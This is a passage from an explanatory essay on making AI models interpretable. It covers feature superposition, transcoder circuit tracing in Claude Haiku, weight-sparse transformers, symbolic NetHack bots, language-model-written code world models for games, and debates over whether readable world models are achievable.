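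If GPT-J stored 28,000 features in this way, giving each dimension one label would leave about 24,000 features unlabeled. The labels would also be wrong. In the table, a reading of 0.31 on the first unit could mean B, E or a faint A, and only the second unit's reading shows which. Nikankin and colleagues could label most of their neurons because they looked only at arithmetic problems. The same neurons may have unrelated functions in other text.

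### Symbols spread across vectors

A network without labelled units can still hold symbols. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky showed how vectors can represent symbolic structure exactly, using tensor products. These preserve the order of symbols, which is lost when their vectors are simply added. If 5 is (1, 2) and 9 is (3, 1), their sum is (4, 3), which could stand for 59 or 95.

Smolensky's method gives each position its own vector as well. Let the tens position be (0.6, 0.8) and the ones position (0.8, −0.6). The tensor product of a digit and a position multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other:

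- 5 in the tens position: (0.6, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6)
- 9 in the ones position: (2.4, −1.8, 0.8, −0.6)
- 59, the sum of the two: (3, −1, 2, 1)

By the same method, 95 is (2.6, 1.8, 2.2, −0.4), so 59 and 95 now have different vectors. The tens digit of 59 can be found by taking the dot product of each half of its vector with the tens position vector. This gives 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1 and 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and (1, 2) is the code for 5. Each of the vector's four entries mixes both digits, yet anyone who knows the position vectors can recover each digit without error. The drawback is that the combined vector's length is the product of the lengths of the digit and position vectors, and it multiplies again with each level of a nested structure.

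Nobody designed language models to use such a scheme, but there is evidence that some have learned something with a similar purpose. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yukang Yang and colleagues (2025) studied patterns such as "pen cup pen, dog sky ...", where the next word should be "dog". They found three kinds of attention head, a component that moves information between words. Heads in early layers turn the words into abstract variables, so that both groups follow the pattern A B A. Heads in middle layers predict that the next variable is A, and heads in later layers retrieve the word that A stands for, here "dog".

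This supports Browning and LeCun's view that a network can learn to manipulate symbols. However, the patterns were simple, and finding which heads handle the variables is a much smaller step than writing out the rules those heads follow.

### A dictionary for the network's activations

If features are directions rather than units, researchers have to find those directions. One common tool is a sparse dictionary, a second network that learns to represent each set of activations as a sum of a few entries from a very long list. Training penalises both inaccurate reconstruction and the use of many entries at once. A dictionary with five entries, one for each feature in the table, would represent the activations (0.31, 0.95) as B alone. But because using one entry is penalised less than using two, it would probably represent (0.62, 0) as a weak A, even though B and E together caused those activations.

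Ameisen and colleagues used a variant called a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, so it can replace the layer, whereas an ordinary dictionary reconstructs a set of activations. In the cross-layer version, a feature can also contribute directly to later layers. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on average for each word or word fragment. With attention held fixed, the contributions to each feature add together, so researchers can graph which features influenced which on a given text.

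This works beyond arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the case of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain. Told to pick one other symptom to ask about, Haiku picked visual disturbances. The graph contained features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although the text never used the word. When the researchers suppressed these features, Haiku instead suggested asking about reduced appetite, which fits a gallbladder disorder. In another case, about a man with possible heart trouble, the researchers could not tell from the graph whether Haiku was weighing the two likely diagnoses against each other.

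Marra and colleagues suggest using circuits and replacement models to study the neural half of a neurosymbolic system, which its symbolic explanations leave out. For now, the method misses a good deal:

- Reconstruction. The largest transcoder for Haiku had an average error of 21.7%. In a smaller, 18-layer model, the version with transcoder features in place of the original units chose the same next word in only 50% of cases, although the test left out the easiest words.
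- Unexplained input. The graphs include "error nodes" for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. When Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source.
- Attention. The method takes the movement of information between words as given. Asked in a multiple-choice question when the Second World War ended, Haiku picked option B, 1945. The graph showed that it copied the letter B, but not how it knew that B was right.
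- Labels. Twelve texts that Haiku continues with the word "during" had no active feature in common, so a label such as "say 'during'" covers many narrower features. Even in arithmetic, the researchers at first took the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" to mean "the sum ends in 5".

The replacement model is also a surrogate, so it can reproduce a layer's output by a different mechanism from the original's. When Ameisen and colleagues changed a feature in both models, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged over the following layers. Lindsey and colleagues, judging their own method, estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the texts they tried. They add that even the successes capture only a small part of what the model does.

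Better tools would not necessarily make the explanation short. Ameisen and colleagues list 2,931 prominent features in the 18-layer model for two-digit addition alone. Each could be written as a rule with a strength attached, but few people would accept that list of rules as an explanation of a task that children do by using a small addition table and carrying a 1.

### Training a network to be readable

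The alternative is to change the network before it learns. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (OpenAI, November 2025) describes language models trained with most weights forced to zero, so each unit has few connections. Suppose the model must close quoted text in a program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A readable circuit might have one unit that detects the opening mark, another that records whether it was single or double, and a connection that carries this information to the end of the quoted text.

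The researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of several simple tasks. In the sparse models, these circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. They were also necessary, because removing only the few units in a circuit severely damaged performance.

Training with a useful degree of sparsity takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training for the same ability. Better software might narrow the gap, since the team had concentrated on making the method work at all. Making the weights sparser also makes a model less capable if its size stays the same. The readable models had at most tens of millions of nonzero weights, while Llama 3.1 8B has eight billion weights in total. Companies are unlikely to build their main products this way while it takes so much more computing, but researchers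 could still use a small readable model to learn what kinds of mechanism to look for in larger ones.

OpenAI also tried to connect the two kinds of model by training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. Training required a mixture of layers from both models to predict text well. If the translation is accurate, a researcher could change a readable unit in the sparse model and observe the effect in the ordinary one.

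A follow-up from July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tests whether people can explain single weights. It compares two sparse models, one trained on code and one on simple stories, with two ordinary models, Pythia-70m and one trained on simple stories. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had explanations that passed the study's checks, far more than in the ordinary models. In an ordinary model, one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each, so an explanation that holds for one kind of text may fail on another.

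## Programs as models of a world: from single games to everything

Explaining a trained network one weight at a time is slow, so some researchers would rather have the model written as a program from the start. The most ambitious target is a world model, which predicts how a situation changes, including in response to actions. A world model for chess, for instance, has to predict that a captured piece leaves the board. Games are a good starting point because their rules are complete and a computer can check every prediction. People disagree about whether the approach could also work outside games.

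### Hand-written bots in a dungeon

In NetHack, a computer game from 1987, the player's hero has to go down through about 50 dungeon levels, retrieve an amulet and climb back out. The screen is made of text characters, so a program can read it without interpreting images. The game is very hard because it has hundreds of kinds of monsters and objects, every game has a new dungeon, and a player whose hero dies has to start over.

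Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022), in *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, report on a contest between trained agents and hand-written bots. It drew 631 submissions. The organisers ranked the finalists by wins and then by median score, and since nobody won a game, the median decided. AutoAscend, the winner, used no neural network. It kept a record of the dungeon, the monsters and the hero's belongings, and chose among strategies that could interrupt one another:

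- Explore the level until a monster appears.
- Fight the monster. The bot gives a score to each of 34 possible actions, such as a blow or a shot in one of eight directions, and takes the highest.
- Break off the fight for emergency healing if the hero is badly hurt.
- Eat fresh corpses until full. If there are none, eat stored rations when hungry, and pray only when fainting.

Symbolic bots took the top three places. AutoAscend's median score was 5,300, nearly three times that of the best entry in the neural track. That entry was a hybrid: a network controlled combat and hand-written rules controlled everything else. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) put the gap between symbolic and neural agents at more than four times in *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, perhaps because they did not count the hybrid as neural.

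According to Hambro and colleagues, the bots won because programmers could write down what they knew, including plans such as "find Minetown", which a network has to discover from rare rewards. But the bots still played poorly. A score of 5,300 is barely above beginner level, and the average winning human game scores 6.98 million. Some entries kept weak heroes on the safer upper levels to protect their median score, and many of those heroes starved. An earlier bot, BotHack, won an older version of NetHack, but *LuckyMera* (2023) reports that it relied mostly on an exploit that no longer works.

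Piterbarg and colleagues later used AutoAscend to generate a large set of example games and trained networks on them. When it learned only from recordings, their best agent had a median score 127% higher than that of earlier purely neural agents. They also found that larger networks and more data would not be enough to match the best symbolic bots. The language models of 2024 did even worse. OpenAI's o1-preview averaged 1.57% progress in BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment*, where 0% is the start, 100% is a win, and progress is based on the deepest dungeon level or the highest experience level reached.

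Those models are long out of date, and by 2026 the distinction between bots and learners had become less clear. In *Agent Plasticity* (2026), coding agents played 2,460 games in batches of ten. After each batch they studied the recordings and revised a library of Python tools for the next one, so the agents now write the kind of code that people wrote in 2021. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) also gives its NetHack agents skills written as code. Both studies measure scores or progress through the dungeon instead of counting wins, which suggests that wins are still rare.

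### Rules written by a language model

AutoAscend is mostly a policy, which means that it specifies what to do. Its programmers had to think of every plan in advance. A code world model contains only the rules of the game, and a separate search finds the plans. Take a simple game in which two players remove one or two stones in turn, and whoever takes the last stone wins. Its rules fit in a few lines of Python:

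```
def legal_actions(s):
    return [n for n in (1, 2) if n <= s["stones"]]

def apply_action(s, n):
    return {"stones": s["stones"] - n, "player": 1 - s["player"]}

def is_terminal(s):
    return s["stones"] == 0
```

With four stones left, the right move is to take one. The opponent then faces three stones and must leave one or two, which the first player can take. The program doesn't contain this advice, but a search that uses the program to try out moves will soon find it.

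Language models can write such programs. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) describes two early systems for worlds without opponents or hidden information. At Google DeepMind, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, extended the idea to two-player games, including card games:

1. The agent plays five games at random and records them.
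2. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads the rules in English together with the recordings and writes the Python functions.
3. Each recorded move becomes a test, in which the program must produce the same next state as the real game. When a test fails, the error message goes back to the language model, which tries again. The agent keeps several versions of the program and mostly works on those that pass many tests or have had few revisions.
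4. To choose a move, the agent runs 1,000 simulations inside the finished program. This method, Monte Carlo tree search, tries promising moves more often than others but keeps exploring.

The study used ten games, four of them invented so that the language model could not have seen them before. In the five games without hidden information, the agent beat Gemini 2.5 Pro playing directly. It also played about as well as a search that used the game's true code, so the programs were missing little.

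Card games are harder because the agent has to guess what it can't see. The language model therefore writes a second function, which takes a player's observations and produces a complete history that could have led to them. In poker, this might be a deal in which the opponent holds a queen. Replaying that history in the program tests whether the player would have seen the same things.

The agent beat or matched Gemini in nine of the ten games, including gin rummy, where its program was plainly wrong. After 500 calls to the language model, the program still predicted only 75% to 79% of new moves correctly, depending on which of the study's figures is used. Lehrach and colleagues attribute the errors to the game's scoring, which has several stages. They say the agent did well anyway because Gemini was a very weak player. A player who fails to give a valid move in time forfeits the game.

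In a stricter version, the recordings never included the hidden cards. The guessing function for a bargaining game passed only 67% of the tests on new games, down from 100%, but the agent's play across the card games did not get much worse. Even if the function had passed every test, its hidden variables could still have been wrong, because a guessed history only has to be possible. The bank's hidden "strained budget" had the same weakness.

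A person can check these programs against the rulebook function by function, which nobody can do with Gemini's weights. The explanation for a particular move is less satisfying, since it is only that the move did well in 1,000 simulated games.

### The rule that random games never reach

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, questioned the tests used to verify these programs. He first confirmed, with newer OpenAI models, that the method works on simple games. In Connect Four, a search using the program a language model had written beat that same model playing directly by 29 games to 1. But the tests come from random play, and a good player reaches positions that random players almost never reach.

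To show the danger, he added a tiebreak to a small war game, so that the remaining pieces decide any game that reaches the move limit. The tiebreak decides 2.5% of random games but about half of those between competent players. A program without this rule can pass every test and predict at least 98% of the positions that its own search visits. In 4,800 games against an opponent that searched with the true rules, the program won 40.4%, counting draws as half, compared with 49.5% when both sides had the true rules.

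He sums up the risk in a formula:

danger = play cost × (1 − *r*)^*N*

The missing rule worsens the results of play by about nine percentage points here. If the probability *r* that a random game triggers the rule is 2.5%, a test of *N* = 5 random games misses the rule 88% of the time, and a test of *N* = 100 misses it 8% of the time. If the rule came up only once in 10,000 random games, a test of 100 games would miss it 99% of the time.

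More examples did not solve the problem. The language models correctly wrote down rules they had been told, but in these experiments they never inferred the missing rule, even from examples chosen to reveal it. Aguilar Martín concludes that they were translating rules rather than discovering them. Completing the written rules and testing on skilled play each worked better. In another game, built to expose the weakness, a faulty guessing function passed all 8,156 checks and then lost every game. Replacing one of the 2,000 random test games with a game by a good player was enough to reveal the fault.

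He designed these games to make the method fail, and he found no such gap in small games with fully stated rules. Anyone who reads the program can still spot a missing tiebreak by comparing the program with the rulebook, if the rulebook includes the tiebreak, but most of the world has no rulebook.

### Do the labels do all the work?

The game programs use names such as "stones" and "player", and readers assume these names are accurate. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) that such names account for most of the apparent advantage of symbolic models.

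Wentworth's example is a Bayes net about a pavement. The season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. Replacing all the names with random strings doesn't change the result of any calculation. The same net could even describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, which affect sleep, which affects the next day's work. He holds that interpreting a model means connecting its internal symbols to things outside it. Without the labels, working out that a node stands for rain is the same kind of problem as working out what a neuron stands for. He adds that neural networks at least have no labels to mislead people.

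He sees little value in a traceable model unless its symbols are grounded. The evidence supports him for quantities that a system has to infer, since reasoning shortcuts are measured cases of wrong labels. His argument is weaker for quantities that appear in the data. As one reader replied, those variables get their names from the data, and so do a network's inputs.

Several people who build structured models objected too. One worked in program synthesis, the automatic search for code that meets a specification or fits examples. He pointed to decision trees that imitate neural networks, including those of Bastani and colleagues, and said that being able to trace a decision back through a tree is already an advantage over a network. He conceded that a large tree may be hard to understand, but said the same is true of any large piece of software.

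Wentworth accepted the comparison but argued that large programs written by people are also hard to interpret, because their variables gradually stop matching what their names suggest. He said many ordinary bugs are of this kind, and he expects the problem to be much worse when a machine generates the program.

A researcher in probabilistic programming, in which people write probabilistic models as code, distinguished whether a model's variables have informative names from whether its structure makes sense to people, which Wentworth had treated as one question. A designer can guarantee that the structure makes sense by limiting the parts the search can use. For example, a program that looks for a model of monthly sales might be allowed to combine only a straight trend, a repeating cycle and a sudden change. An analyst could tell from any model it found whether the sales are seasonal, because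 the mathematics of a cycle defines what that part means. Even if random strings replaced the names, the analyst could soon work this out.

The same researcher listed large symbolic models that are useful and readable even though no one person understands them in full: the Unity game engine, which models physical objects, Pixar's RenderMan, which models light, and GLEAMviz, which simulates epidemics. But people wrote all three, and the researcher said in 2022 that automatic methods were far from being able to write such programs. Language models have since become much better at writing code, but the code world models described above cover only single games.

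Another objection was that structure limits what a model can compute. A system built on a Bayes net produces its answers with a known inference procedure, even if the net is huge. Discovering that a neural network used the same procedure would be great progress, but with a Bayes net, researchers know this from the start. Wentworth partly agreed, but he noted that a Bayes net alone, without the procedure, is a circuit much like a neural network.

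### M against N

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, thought Wentworth was broadly right but his title went too far. Suppose a network needs *N* unlabelled parameters for a task and a probabilistic program needs only *M*. If *M* is 5 and *N* is 5,000, the program is obviously easier to interpret. If *M* is a trillion and *N* is a quadrillion, Byrnes wrote, neither is interpretable in practice. The network is a thousand times larger in both cases, so whether people can read the program depends mostly on its absolute size, not on how much smaller it is than the network.

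Byrnes expects that a model able to do everything people can do would have at least millions of parts, and perhaps trillions. It would need to include, for example, that tires are usually black, that some people disapprove of white clothes after Labor Day, and when to try a certain inequality in a mathematics problem. He also doubts that anyone could name in English the hunches a great physicist relies on. He thinks neural networks are even worse, but objects that people who favour structured models treat that relative advantage as a solution.

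According to a further comment, *M* could be much smaller than *N* if people understand the process well enough to constrain the model tightly, as in physics, or if the data are so noisy that a simple model already extracts everything that can be learned from them. Newton's law and the Florida rule lists fit this description well. The six million rules that AnyBURL learned for a single knowledge graph show what can happen when neither condition holds.

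### Why a good predictor can't be simple

Byrnes's estimate rests on intuition. A theorem that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, published in 2006 seems to give it a mathematical basis. It concerns programs that read a sequence of zeros and ones and guess the next one. A predictor learns a sequence if, from some point on, it makes no more mistakes. The complexity *K* of a sequence or a program is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The core of the proof is short:

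1. Take any predictor *p* and build a sequence in which each new digit is the opposite of what *p* guesses.
2. By construction, *p* is wrong every time and never learns this sequence.
3. A program for the sequence needs only a copy of *p* and an instruction to output the opposite. The sequence's complexity is therefore at most *K*(*p*) + *c*, where *c* is a small constant.
4. Now suppose that *p* learns every sequence with complexity up to *n*. The sequence that defeats it must then have a complexity above *n*, so *K*(*p*) > *n* − *c*.

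For example, a simple predictor guesses 0 first and then always repeats the last digit. It is wrong at every step on the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on. A predictor that also handles alternation needs a longer program, and it will fail on some other sequence. No computable predictor of limited length can learn to predict every sequence.

*Glass box learners want to be black box* (Cole Wyeth, 2025) uses the theorem to argue against the hope of a short, beautiful and transparent algorithm for intelligence. Wyeth thinks such an algorithm could be short at the start but not after it has learned. The procedure that trains a language model is fairly simple, but the trained model, which then learns from whatever text a user gives it, is enormously complicated. He adds that a maximally compressed object looks like random noise, because any remaining pattern would allow further compression. If understanding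 is a form of compression, a system that understands a great deal will look like noise from outside. He describes the essay as "intuitive speculation" with some mathematical support.

The theorem does rule out a short program that predicts everything. A readable model of the whole world, if one is possible, would have to be so long that nobody could keep all of it in mind. Legg also showed that beyond a moderate level of complexity, Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what mathematicians can prove about such predictors.

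But the theorem does not show that the long program must be unreadable. It concerns only a program's length, not its organisation. Wikipedia is long too, but people can use it without memorising it, because they can find the article they need and understand it without reading most of the others. The theorem also sets only a minimum length, so a model may be longer. Compressing Wikipedia makes its text look like noise, but the uncompressed version has the same content and is readable. Wyeth's point about noise therefore applies only to a system under pressure to be as compact as possible.

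The theorem also doesn't apply to any one sequence. A million random digits followed by zeros forever form a complex sequence, yet a predictor that always guesses 0 will eventually be right every time. Legg's minimum applies to a predictor that must learn all sequences up to a certain complexity, but a model of our world has to predict only our world. We can't learn from the theorem how complicated our world is or whether it divides into parts that people can study separately.

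### Are tires black in the source code?

Byrnes returned to the subject after reading a 2022 tweet by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn about the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky seemed to think developers could have avoided the inscrutability of today's systems. In *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, Byrnes (2025) asked whether people would have written facts such as "tires are usually black" directly into an advanced AI's source code.

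If the source code itself contained the facts about tires, Yudkowsky argued, it would be hopelessly long, because there are many types of tire, some aren't black, and black ones stop looking black when they are muddy. Cyc's staff spent decades writing down such facts. If the code doesn't contain them, it must define an algorithm that learns them. That algorithm might be simple and clear, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, and Yudkowsky calls GPT-3 itself inscrutable.

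Some of those who replied suggested an option between the two, in which a learning algorithm might store what it learns in a known format. People could then find the entry for tires and see what the system uses it for, even among a billion entries. This is a real alternative, and AnyBURL and the code world models are small examples of it, because people choose the format and a program learns the content. It does not answer Byrnes's question about how to name a billion entries.

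Another reply came from software security. To make a complicated program secure, engineers restrict how programmers may write it, so that proofs about it are easy. They rarely take an arbitrary program and prove things about it afterwards. The Collatz problem shows how hard it can be to prove things about even a simple program. Start with any positive whole number, halve it if it is even, triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat. From 6, the sequence runs 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Anyone can read the rule, but nobody has proved that every starting number leads to 1. A learning method that can produce any program may produce one that contains a problem like this, even if its lines are readable.

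Some readers suggested dividing the system instead, so that its model of the world could be as opaque as necessary while people could still read and set its goals. Others agreed with Byrnes and went further. One, who had worked with veterans of the rule-based systems of the 1980s, argued that real problems require weighing many uncertain pieces of evidence, which leads to large tables of numbers. That describes perception and speech well, but an additive model also weighs uncertain evidence, and people can read its curves.

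### Two plans for a readable model of everything

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, proposed what he calls a Scientist AI in a February 2025 paper with colleagues. It would explain the world and answer questions, but have no goals and take no actions. One part, the world model, proposes theories that could explain the data. The other part answers questions by weighing the theories:

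P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

The asthma pattern in the pneumonia records shows how this would work, again with invented numbers. Suppose one theory is that asthma itself lowers the risk of death, and another is that intensive care does. Medical knowledge makes the first unlikely, so the system gives it a probability of 10% and the second 90%. If an asthmatic stays at home, the risk of death is 5% under the first theory and 30% under the second, so the system estimates the risk as 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.30, or 27.5%. Bengio and colleagues also want to use such a system as a guardrail for AI agents. If an agent proposed to send this patient home and the hospital's limit on the risk of death was 10%, the guardrail would block the action.

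The theories would be the readable part. A doctor could see both theories, disagree with the 10%, and ask which new data would distinguish them. But there are too many possible theories to list, so Bengio and colleagues plan to train neural networks to propose theories and approximate the sum. A reader could check the content of a theory but not how the network arrived at the theory's probability. Wentworth's objection also applies to any quantity that appears in a theory but not in the data.

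Thane Ruthenis, an independent researcher, made a more radical proposal in September 2025. He wants an automatic method for producing a standalone world model, with no agent attached, in a symbolic language. The model would have to be powerful enough to contain knowledge that people lack, such as how to interpret neural networks fully. Reading it should be hard work of a kind that people know how to do, like studying a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook. It should have a clear hierarchy, so that a reader can go from a general topic to a specific one without reading the rest.

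When a critic cited Legg's theorem against the plan, the answer was the comparison with Wikipedia. That is a good answer to the theorem, but it doesn't show that an algorithm could produce a model as easy to navigate. Wikipedia is easy to navigate because people wrote it for other people, using concepts they already shared. Ruthenis is betting that the world divides into modules and that an algorithm can find them. If people have no concepts for the most accurate divisions, the model could be well organised and still very hard to read.

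Both proposals appeared as plans, without a working system. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop his. The readable world models that researchers had demonstrated by late 2026 were programs for games and simulated environments. They differ in who writes the program.

*Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a readable world model as a representation that coding agents can examine and reason about. Its world model is the environment's source code, which people have already written. An agent reads this code and writes a program that acts in the environment. The study tests whether such programs can compete with trained policies after far less practice. It provides little evidence about whether a machine could write the world model.

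ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of that, because it consists of small games whose rules the player must discover. The agent in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) writes its guesses about a game as a Python program, checks the program against everything it has observed, simplifies it, and uses it to plan before making a move. The agent completely solved 15 of the 25 public games with GPT-5.5 and eight with the slightly older GPT-5.4. It evidently inferred some rules it had not been told, which Aguilar Martín's language models failed to do. The tasks were very different, though, and an ARC-AGI-3 agent can choose its own experiments. The paper calls its evidence preliminary, since the results varied between runs and the agent had not yet played the private games.

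*Schema* (2026) describes a similar system whose language model never changes. The system stores everything it learns about an environment as revisions to a program, so a person can inspect and replay each one. The paper also describes Alice, a related system that uses its failed revisions. Suppose a player walks through a door, and later a door of the same colour stays shut. Changing the rule to "doors are solid" explains the second event but contradicts the first. The conflict shows that the program is missing a distinction, perhaps whether the player was carrying a key, and Alice then searches for it.
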